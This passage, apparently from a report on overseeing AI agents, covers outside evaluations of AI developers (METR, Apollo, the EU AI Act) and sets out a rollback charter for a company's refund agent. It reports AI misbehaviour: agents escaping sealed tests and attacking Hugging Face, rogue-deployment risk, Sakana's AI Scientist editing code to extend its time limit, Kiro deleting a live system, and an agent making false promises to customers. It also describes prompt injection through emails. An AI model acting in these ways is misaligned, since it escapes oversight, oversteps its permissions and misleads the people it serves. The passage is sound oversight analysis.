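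The public record is too incomplete to count successes and failures. Kolter's two delays may have prevented serious harm or made little difference, and the company may have stopped other tests that never became news. Outsiders learn about agents that got out much more often than about agents that someone stopped in time.

The dates also show that one body could not have made every decision. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart and were attacking Hugging Face four days after it. Part-time directors can't react that quickly, so the power to stop a test has to belong to people on call. But there is usually time to think before approving a restart. The test OpenAI was resuming on July 7 was internal and driven mainly by a model that only a few of its own staff used, so a reviewer could have taken another week to examine it without cutting off any customers.

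## Outside review of AI developers: METR, embedded evaluators and audit laws

METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's agents only after the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders can begin sooner if they review a company at regular intervals, work inside it, or have a legal right of access. AI developers tried the first two approaches in 2026. Reviewers saw more than before and gained more freedom to publish, but the companies still decided what to stop.

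### A review of four companies' internal agents

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using in their own work. It wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

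Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how their staff used and monitored agents. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very robust against the companies' security. It expected the agents to become substantially better at this within months.

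METR reviewed each company over a fixed period instead of reviewing a product before its release, and it planned to repeat the reviews. A review tied to product launches might have missed the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

After the tests, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which of its non-public facts could appear in the public report. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Any company could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. If a later report covers only three companies, readers won't know whether a fourth withdrew because it disliked METR's findings.

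METR also disclosed that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and had avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, explaining that its work depends on good relationships with them. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stood by its conclusions, and its disclosure helps readers judge them. But a reviewer with a legal right to enter would not have needed to make these compromises.

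METR could advise the companies privately, investigate with their consent and publish its findings, but it could not veto an expansion or order a rollback.

### What METR disputed at Anthropic

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company estimates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by the models was very low. The next spring, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic sent a revision three weeks after the first.

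METR later criticized Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report more sharply. The report argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) accepted that conclusion in May but did not think Anthropic had supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also complained that Anthropic had overlooked what might happen if AI greatly sped up AI research before it could do all of that research.

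METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but probably would have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The tests are the better evidence, since an absence of reports is a clean record like the refund agent's. METR then updated its review to account for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), still found the support for the conclusion inadequate.

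A company can easily use a mixed verdict like this as publicity by quoting the agreement and leaving out the criticism. METR's best protection is that it can publish the whole review, so anyone can compare it with the company's version.

In its next Risk Report, published on August 14, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that estimate in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.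 The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

The August report shows why reading a company's account isn't enough. Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon had been off in contractors' chats for eleven months. Another summary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), lists an occasion when unrestricted agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. A reviewer who sees only the report learns of such lapses after the company has noticed and decided to disclose them.

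### Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

METR had much more access for its next review. It spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and staff interviews.

Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic planned to make its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happened inside its AI development by the time it reached that point.

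In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold.

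In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators in the Hugging Face case, went further, saying it looked as if the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

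METR estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, and that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. The true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times that of the year before. That range is too wide to show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, so it matters a lot who decides when the evidence is unclear. METR could publish its doubts, but Anthropic decided how to classify its own models, much as the shuttle program's managers decided whether a foam loss counted as an anomaly.

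### Evidence the public can't see

Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does include a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to weigh it.

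Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks and take new steps on safety and security.

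His argument is a good reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't rule out showing them to a second reviewer bound to secrecy. For now, nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the work by repeating it, as engineering colleges did with the pollution measurements in Gujarat, so readers have to trust METR's judgment.

### Money and access

According to its *Featured Research*, METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and free usage. METR can afford this policy because it has donors, and its *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. Donations make METR less dependent on any one developer's money, but it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

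Other evaluators do take payment from developers. OpenAI offers to pay everyone who assesses its models, though some decline. OpenAI promised in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that payment never depends on the result. But it also published contract excerpts that made the contract's terms confidential and required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. That control over publication could influence an assessor more than the fee does.

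The consulting company Accenture has closer commercial ties to the developer it will evaluate. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, to evaluate its models and safeguards. Anthropic pays for this work, although Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do honest work, but a harsh report could cost it other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation fee.

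### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to the idea on September 12, 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Accenture was the first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

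A team from METR started work a month later, while Accenture's access was still limited, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team may not share its work even with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

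METR can publish findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. One of them said Anthropic's position had changed by October 8. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

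Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

1. Evaluators at the first level investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, is at this level.
2. At the second level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
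3. The third level adds employee-like access. METR's team is here.

Anthropic starts new evaluators at the lowest level so that they can first learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company. It has a legitimate interest in finding out whether an evaluator can keep secrets. But newcomers are the reviewers most likely to notice what everyone else has come to accept, and this system gives them the least freedom to report it. Anthropic could solve part of the problem by bringing in new people from an organization it already trusts.

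### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI had tried a more restricted arrangement in the summer. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for three weeks to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers had OpenAI staff with them on site and used company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

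On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations for the first phase of its embedded evaluations. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected their terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to work secretly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A wider assessment of its monitoring depends on further agreement.
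- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests for misbehavior. It can't share results about internal-only models with the public.
- Goodfire will analyze what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These evaluators will see material that outsiders almost never see, including unfinished models and training data. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But it can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused.

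Thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging, can speak only to certain people, and are not assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Such a check might have revealed that OpenAI's monitoring was missing from the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase and as part of meeting the White House accord, so it may widen them later.

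Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who don't know which conversations are safe will probably say less.

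The main arrangements differ both in what reviewers could see and in what the company could keep from the public.

| Review | What the reviewers could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Internal models and non-public information | Withhold non-public facts or leave silently before approving any, but not block the report |
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal Risk Report | Veto or redact the review |
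| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Internal data, test scores and staff interviews | Redact non-public information, which METR could disclose |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk staff see | Redact narrow categories, which METR could challenge |
| Summer test of OpenAI's monitoring | Code, documents and some staff, with an escort | Redact without the reviewers being free to say so |
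| Apollo inside OpenAI | Selected models, training records and researchers | Redact confidential evidence and decline to confirm what staff said |

### Six people for a whole company

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks METR's team at Anthropic is far too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the internal documents, and that some things will go unreviewed. The Navy's SUBSAFE program, by comparison, sends 20 to 30 people to audit one submarine. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

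A small team can't read everything, but it can learn a lot from a sample, though only if it chooses the sample itself, as the Hugging Face investigators did when they checked their evidence. At Anthropic, METR's team could pick a few agents each week, read their full records and see whether the company's monitors had caught what they should.

Money alone won't solve the shortage of evaluators quickly. The $1 billion that Accenture expects to spend could train many, but experienced people have to teach them. Reuters describes a proposal that would worsen the shortage by barring evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time. Developers want this because they fear leaks, but evaluators who have seen several companies can recognize when one has come to accept something the others would not.

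### Who can stop an agent or a training run

None of the announced terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a test, a training run or a release. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can report incidents and check whether it keeps its commitments, but that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. One argument for this division is that managers may become careless if they expect an outsider to catch their mistakes, a concern that also arose over the Titan IV rocket's software.

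During cybersecurity tests that Anthropic believed were sealed off, Claude models reached the open internet and got into the systems of real organizations. METR is investigating those incidents. In its August 31 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which models train) for several weeks.

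This is the company's own account, and it describes a response to harm that had already occurred. Anthropic acted before it had any embedded evaluators, so the pause is evidence that a developer can restrain itself, but not of what outsiders would add. They would probably add most at the restart, when the people judging whether it is safe to resume work are the ones who want to resume it. An evaluator with METR's access could examine the same evidence and publish any disagreement. The company could still go ahead, but it would be overruling a written judgment, like an Air Force commander who overrules the Aerospace Corporation's letter.

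### Audits under an accord or a law

In late September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to partner with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores its auditor breaks a public promise but not a law. CNBC reported that questions about funding, access and reporting remained open, so each company can largely decide whom to hire, what to show them and how to respond to a bad finding.

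The European Union's AI Act gives regulators much more power over developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code. The developer doesn't choose the experts, which removes the conflict of interest that undermined audits in Gujarat.

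After a bad finding, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers, which began to apply in August 2026, are the strongest form of outside review because the Commission can act against a model that people already use.

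However, the Act does not require the Commission to audit every developer each year. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so it would probably have excluded the research model that attacked Hugging Face. The Frontier Risk Report covered models of that kind, but METR could examine them only because the companies agreed.

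Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. An early version of SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defense in some injury lawsuits. That defense would have given developers a reason to seek an audit, but if they could choose which approved organization to use, a lenient one might have attracted more business. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with a state agency and that people be able to report their misconduct. Registration would help the public identify bad auditors, but it would not control which auditors developers hire.

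Federal law could replace state rules of this kind. Thezvi doubted that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was better than no new law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Another critic, Nathan Calvin, saw good provisions in the bill but thought the federal government would seemingly find it very hard to block a model under it. For outside review, the important question is whether a national law would give auditors access that developers can't withdraw.

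### Companies that only deploy agents

Nearly all of this review concerns the companies that develop models. METR might find that a model is unlikely to start a rogue deployment, and the European Commission might find that its developer has managed the serious risks. Neither would have looked at the refund company, which lets its agent change a customer's address and then pay $500 to a new card. The danger comes from those permissions, because even a well-behaved model could follow a thief's instructions.

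Embedded evaluators can't easily fill this gap from the developer's side. Anthropic does not give METR access to customer data, which protects the refund company's customers but prevents METR from seeing how the agent treats them. The refund company sees only the public version of METR's findings. If the evaluators find a weakness that affects payment agents, the company may learn about it only after the developer has fixed it, or not at all.

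METR's reviews of Anthropic also address a larger scale of risk, mainly catastrophes, so a manager can learn little about fraud from a rating of "low". The manager's agent could send $500 to a thief every day without changing METR's estimate.

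## A charter for rolling back agent autonomy in a company that deploys agents

A company that deploys agents sets most of the agents' limits itself, and it often tightens them only after something goes wrong. Amazon tightened its limits after an outage in December 2025. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what caused it but report the same new rule.

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people told a newspaper that engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had let an AI coding agent called Kiro change a live system. They said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. AWS reportedly gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally have required.

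Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected one service, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for permission by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The newspaper had also reported a second outage involving another AI tool, but an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon.

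According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. But Amazon's remedy was to make peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that this review had been missing. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, told TechTarget that nobody should have so much access without peer review, "AI or not". Amazon is probably not unusual. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a tool for checking code, only 48 percent said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it.

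The argument resumed in March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting to discuss it. The newspaper also reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon already had ordinary code review, but The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described a special approval rule for AI output as new.

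Amazon called the reports of new approval requirements false. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, and none involved AI-written code. But CNBC obtained a note in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The peer review rule from December is the only one that both sides accept.

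While these outages were happening, Amazon was pushing its engineers to use AI more. It had reportedly set a goal for 80 percent of developers to use AI for coding every week (Jacobs, *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*). By May, some employees were reportedly using AI unnecessarily to raise their scores. In guidelines published in October, Amazon called adoption rates a "deeply flawed" measure when managers look at them apart from results (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*).

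Peer review is sensible because a second engineer may well stop a command that would delete a live system. But that engineer has the same usage target as the first and looks at one change at a time. Someone without that target also needs to ask whether an agent should have an engineer's permissions at all.

### Six exceptions

The refund company can ask that question before it loses any money. Suppose its agent reached the $500 limit through six exceptions, including the four from the original example. All the figures for this company are invented.

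| Month | What the agent gained | Reason | Check that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| November | Pay up to $200 alone | Holiday queue | A clerk approved refunds between $50 and $200 |
| December | Correct customer records | Mistyped addresses | Only clerks could change an address |
| January | Pay onto a new card | Customers had lost cards | Money went back to the original card |
| February | Pay one customer several times a week | Orders arrived in several parcels | A weekly limit per customer |
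| March | Work without a weekly spot check | The check had found nothing | A clerk looked at a sample of payments |
| April | Pay up to $500 alone | No trouble at $200 | A clerk approved refunds between $200 and $500 |

April's permissions differ from March's by one number, but unlike October's, they allow a thief who takes over a customer's account to change the address, add a card and collect $500 several times a week without a clerk checking.

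### The charter

A charter for this company could contain these rules:

1. The audit committee of the company's board appoints two reviewers and pays them from the board's budget. Only the committee can dismiss them.
2. Each reviewer serves two years, and one of them leaves every year. Neither may take a job in the agent program for two years afterward.
3. The reviewers read the agent's raw logs directly and may test the agent with false accounts, without warning the manager.
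4. The reviewers decide what counts as an exception or an incident.
5. Every exception needs a reviewer's approval and expires after 90 days unless a reviewer renews it.
6. Every three months, the reviewers compare everything the agent can do with the limits the company approved at the start.
7. Either reviewer can order a rollback immediately, without showing that the agent has caused harm, and must explain it in writing within two days.
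8. The manager can appeal to the committee, which decides within five working days. The rollback stands in the meantime.
9. The program cannot restore a permission without a reviewer.
10. When reviewers order a rollback, they state what evidence would end it.
11. The company keeps enough trained clerks to do the work that a rollback would return to them.

The charter gives the reviewers sole authority over waivers, which the Columbia board wanted its proposed technical authority to have. It also gives them power over classification, which might have helped more. The agent has to wait for the result of an appeal, whereas a NASA program can usually proceed "at risk" during a dispute.

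The charter uses two reviewers with overlapping terms because new inspectors tend to report more problems than returning ones but know less about the work. Replacing one reviewer each year pairs a newcomer with someone who remembers why the company set its limits. The charter bars reviewers from joining the program because a reviewer who hopes to work for its manager has a reason to please that manager.

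The reviewers also need working hours set aside for the job. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of a laboratory that tests how well agents do research tasks, Passi and Singh warn that organizations often make people responsible for supervising agents without giving them the time or authority to do it. These supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for failures that others shaped. Passi and Singh also note that very reliable agents can be harder to supervise, because people become complacent and find failures harder to notice.

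### Why exceptions should expire

At the refund company, an exception now lasts until somebody objects to it, and the people who benefit have no reason to object. With an expiry date, the old limit returns unless the manager justifies the exception again with evidence from the past 90 days. The shuttle program's waivers had no expiry dates, and many had gone ten years without a review.

Six exceptions that expire every 90 days mean about 24 renewals a year. Two reviewers can manage that, but they may start to approve renewals without considering them carefully. Subbarayalu illustrates this in *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI* with a team that approves 40 messages from an agent every day. The average review takes 4 minutes at the start and 22 seconds after six months, so the daily total falls from more than two and a half hours to less than 15 minutes. Subbarayalu, a consultant at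 PwC, cites no source for the figures, but a company can easily collect its own. She recommends tracking how long approvals take, since the number of approvals will look the same even as reviews get shorter.

The reviewers should also consider all six exceptions together at each renewal. The manager may have a good argument for new cards and another for correcting addresses, but neither covers an agent that can do both. The agent itself should have an expiry date. In another of Subbarayalu's illustrations, an agent built for a marketing campaign keeps its access to customer data for three months after the campaign ends because nobody shuts it down.

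### Making a rollback hold

An order to lower the limit has no lasting effect if the manager can raise it again or the agent can find a way around it. Passi and Singh describe a test in which The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, tried to edit the code to extend a time limit after its experiments ran past it. The refund agent's limits therefore have to be kept in systems that neither the agent nor its program controls.

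One of these systems is the agent's account with the payment company. The agent should have its own credentials, which allow only the actions it needs. Kiro reportedly worked with an engineer's permissions, so any mistake in the engineer's access also applied to the agent. With separate credentials, the reviewers can withdraw the agent's access to new cards without locking out the clerks, and they can tell from the logs whether the agent or a clerk made a payment.

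Another safeguard is an approval step that the agent can't skip. Subbarayalu calls this a policy gate, a separate program that checks each action before it happens. When the agent proposes a refund, the gate looks up the amount, the card and any recent change of address, then pays the refund, refuses it or sends it to a clerk. Instructions in the agent's prompt are a weaker protection, because a customer's email could contain text that makes the agent ignore them. The gate also has to check other agents' actions, or the refund agent could pass a forbidden payment to an agent with wider permissions.

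The company can also ask its payment provider to block the agent's refunds above a daily total. This cap still works if the gate fails.

Someone from the program and a reviewer should both have to approve raising any of these limits, but either can lower a limit alone. The company's security staff, who don't report to the program manager, would hold the administrator passwords. After every rollback, a reviewer should request a $60 refund from a test account and check whether the request reaches a clerk. The reviewers also need a complete list of where the agent runs, which OpenAI apparently lacked in July 2026.

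Spending limits don't restrict what an agent promises customers. Subbarayalu describes an insurance agent that confirmed in writing that a customer's policy included a protection it did not have, and nobody noticed for three weeks. A refund agent that can pay only $50 could still tell a customer that the company will pay $900. The gate therefore has to check the agent's messages to customers as well as its payments.

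### When a rollback is worth its cost

Suppose that returning the agent to $50 costs $40,000 a week in overtime, slow refunds and lost customers, and that it prevents a fraud that would cost $5 million. If *p* is the chance of that fraud in a given week, the rollback pays for itself on average when

*p* × $5,000,000 > $40,000, or *p* > 0.8 percent.

The manager faces a different calculation. The queue and the overtime count fully against the program, but suppose that only a tenth of the fraud loss does, because the rest falls on the company as a whole. For the manager, the rollback is worthwhile when

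*p* × $500,000 > $40,000, or *p* > 8 percent.

When the weekly risk of fraud is between 0.8 and 8 percent, a rollback would benefit the company, but even an honest manager would see no reason to order one. A weekly risk of 0.8 percent amounts to about a one in three chance of fraud over a year. At 8 percent, the yearly chance is nearly 99 percent, so the manager would wait until fraud was almost certain to happen within a year.

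Reviewers can be biased in the other direction. If people blame them for every fraud but hardly notice the queue, they might count the whole loss but only a tenth of the cost, and order a rollback at a weekly risk of 0.08 percent. The audit committee should therefore see what each rollback cost and judge the reviewers on that too. It should not punish the manager for receiving one. Amazon's October guidelines describe cases where AI tools don't help with someone's work as "a finding, not a failing", and a company could treat a rollback the same way.

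Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare fraud to a tenth of a percent, but with these costs the reviewer only needs to think that the chance of fraud this week is more than about 1 in 125.

By the same arithmetic, a smaller rollback is often the better choice. A thief would need 10,000 refunds of $500 each to take $5 million. If the fraud depends on new cards, a cap of $10,000 a day on refunds to new cards would limit the loss to $70,000 a week, and might cost the company only $2,000 a week in delays. With that cap in place, and if somebody would notice the fraud within a week, a full rollback would be worth its cost only if the weekly risk of fraud were above 57 percent. A reviewer could impose the cap the same day and then investigate whether a stricter limit is needed.

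### What a clean sample proves

Once the agent is back at $50, the manager will want its permissions restored and will probably point to its clean record. Suppose a reviewer picks 300 of its actions at random and finds no failures. If 1 percent of its actions were failures, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So the reviewer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

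That sounds reassuring, but the agent takes 40,000 actions a month, and 1 percent of those is 400 failures. To bring the limit down to 40 failures a month, the reviewer would need about 3,000 actions without a failure. (A quick way to estimate the highest plausible rate after a clean sample is to divide 3 by the number of actions.)

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every failure. A reviewer who misses 30 percent of failures could find nothing wrong in 300 actions even if the agent failed about 570 times a month.

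A random sample may also contain very few of the dangerous cases. Suppose 200 of the month's actions are payments to a new card soon after a change of address. A sample of 300 would include one or two of them on average, and more than a fifth of samples would include none. The reviewer should check all 200 and use the random sample for everything else.

Even if the agent has made no mistakes on $50 refunds, reviewers can infer little about how it would handle $500 refunds alone. They would learn more from a trial in which the agent recommends whether to pay each larger refund and a clerk decides without seeing the recommendation. The reviewers can then examine every case where the agent would have paid and the clerk refused. During the trial, they should also try to cheat the agent from test accounts, since ordinary customers rarely attempt the frauds that matter most.

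If the agent passes, its permissions can return in stages, as Boeing's did, perhaps with a $100 limit for one month and a $200 limit for the next. The permissions to change addresses and to pay onto new cards should return separately, if at all, because a thief needs both. If the developer replaces the agent's underlying model during the trial, the reviewers may have to start again.

The reviewers should write down all these conditions when they order the rollback, before the manager starts pressing them to end it.

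### Two reviewers who miss the same things

A second reviewer helps only by catching problems that the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 percent of problems. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. If they miss exactly the same problems, both miss 30 percent, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is 0.09 + 0.21*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their mistakes. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss about 20 percent.

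This matters most when one of the reviewers is an AI system. An AI reviewer can read all 40,000 actions, which no person could do, but it may have the same weaknesses as the agent, especially if both use the same model. A forged email that misleads the agent into treating a customer's card as lost may also mislead the reviewer. The AI systems that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack often accepted as true what the attacking agents had written about themselves.

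The company can reduce the overlap by using a model from another developer and showing it the payment records without the agent's explanations. A persuasive email can't affect simple rules in ordinary software, such as one that holds any payment to a new card within a week of an address change. The company could measure the overlap by giving both reviewers the same planted problems, as in the earlier test of old and new reviewers. If about 9 out of 100 problems get past both reviewers, the second reviewer is useful, but if nearly 30 do, the company should find a different one.

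Reviewers can share blind spots too. Two reviewers from the payments team would probably notice the same frauds and miss the same mistakes in customer records. The audit committee should choose people from different backgrounds, even if one of them knows less about refunds.

### Newcomers and false alarms

A new reviewer will sometimes be wrong. Someone who doesn't know that the company sends large orders in several parcels may suspect fraud when one customer gets three refunds in a week. The manager can explain this in a few minutes, and the other reviewer, who has been there for a year, can confirm it. To keep a fresh view for as long as possible, the newcomer should read the original limits and the current permissions before meeting the program's staff. The newcomer's questions will take little time to address, and the staff may find that they have no good answer to some of them.

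False alarms can be common even with a good reviewer, because real danger is rare. Suppose that in 10 of every 1,000 weeks, the agent is about to cause a $5 million loss. The reviewer recognizes the danger and orders a rollback in 9 of those weeks, but also orders one in 5 percent of the safe weeks. About 50 of the roughly 59 rollbacks would then be unnecessary. If each lasts a week, all 59 together would cost about $2.4 million and prevent $45 million in losses.

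On these figures the company should keep the reviewer, but the manager would see someone who is wrong five times out of six. Managers may stop cooperating with the reviewer, and the audit committee may start to uphold every appeal. Smaller rollbacks help because people forgive a false alarm more easily if it only held up payments to new cards for two days. The committee should also compare the reviewer's record with what it would expect from a good reviewer, since one who never raises a false alarm is probably waiting too long to order rollbacks.

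### Agents that work faster than reviewers

The agent takes 40,000 actions a month, or about 55 an hour, day and night. If each were a $500 refund to a thief, the company could lose over $220,000 while its reviewers slept for eight hours. An agent under attack might act much faster than its average.

The reviewers therefore have to make some decisions in advance. The daily cap limits the loss while nobody is watching. The company can also set triggers that lower the agent's level automatically, such as when refunds to new cards double within an hour. Subbarayalu recommends choosing these triggers before an incident to make the response faster and more consistent. If a trigger goes off at night, the clerk on call can keep the agent paused, but only a reviewer can restart it. This is because a restart can usually wait, as OpenAI's could have in July 2026.

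Fast intervention also depends on knowing what is happening. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell what an agent has done or when to pause it. They recommend that companies make access to the relevant logs a condition of adopting an agent, so that access after a failure doesn't depend on the vendor's goodwill. The refund company should put this requirement in its contract and keep its own copy of the logs where the program's staff can't delete them.

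### Small companies

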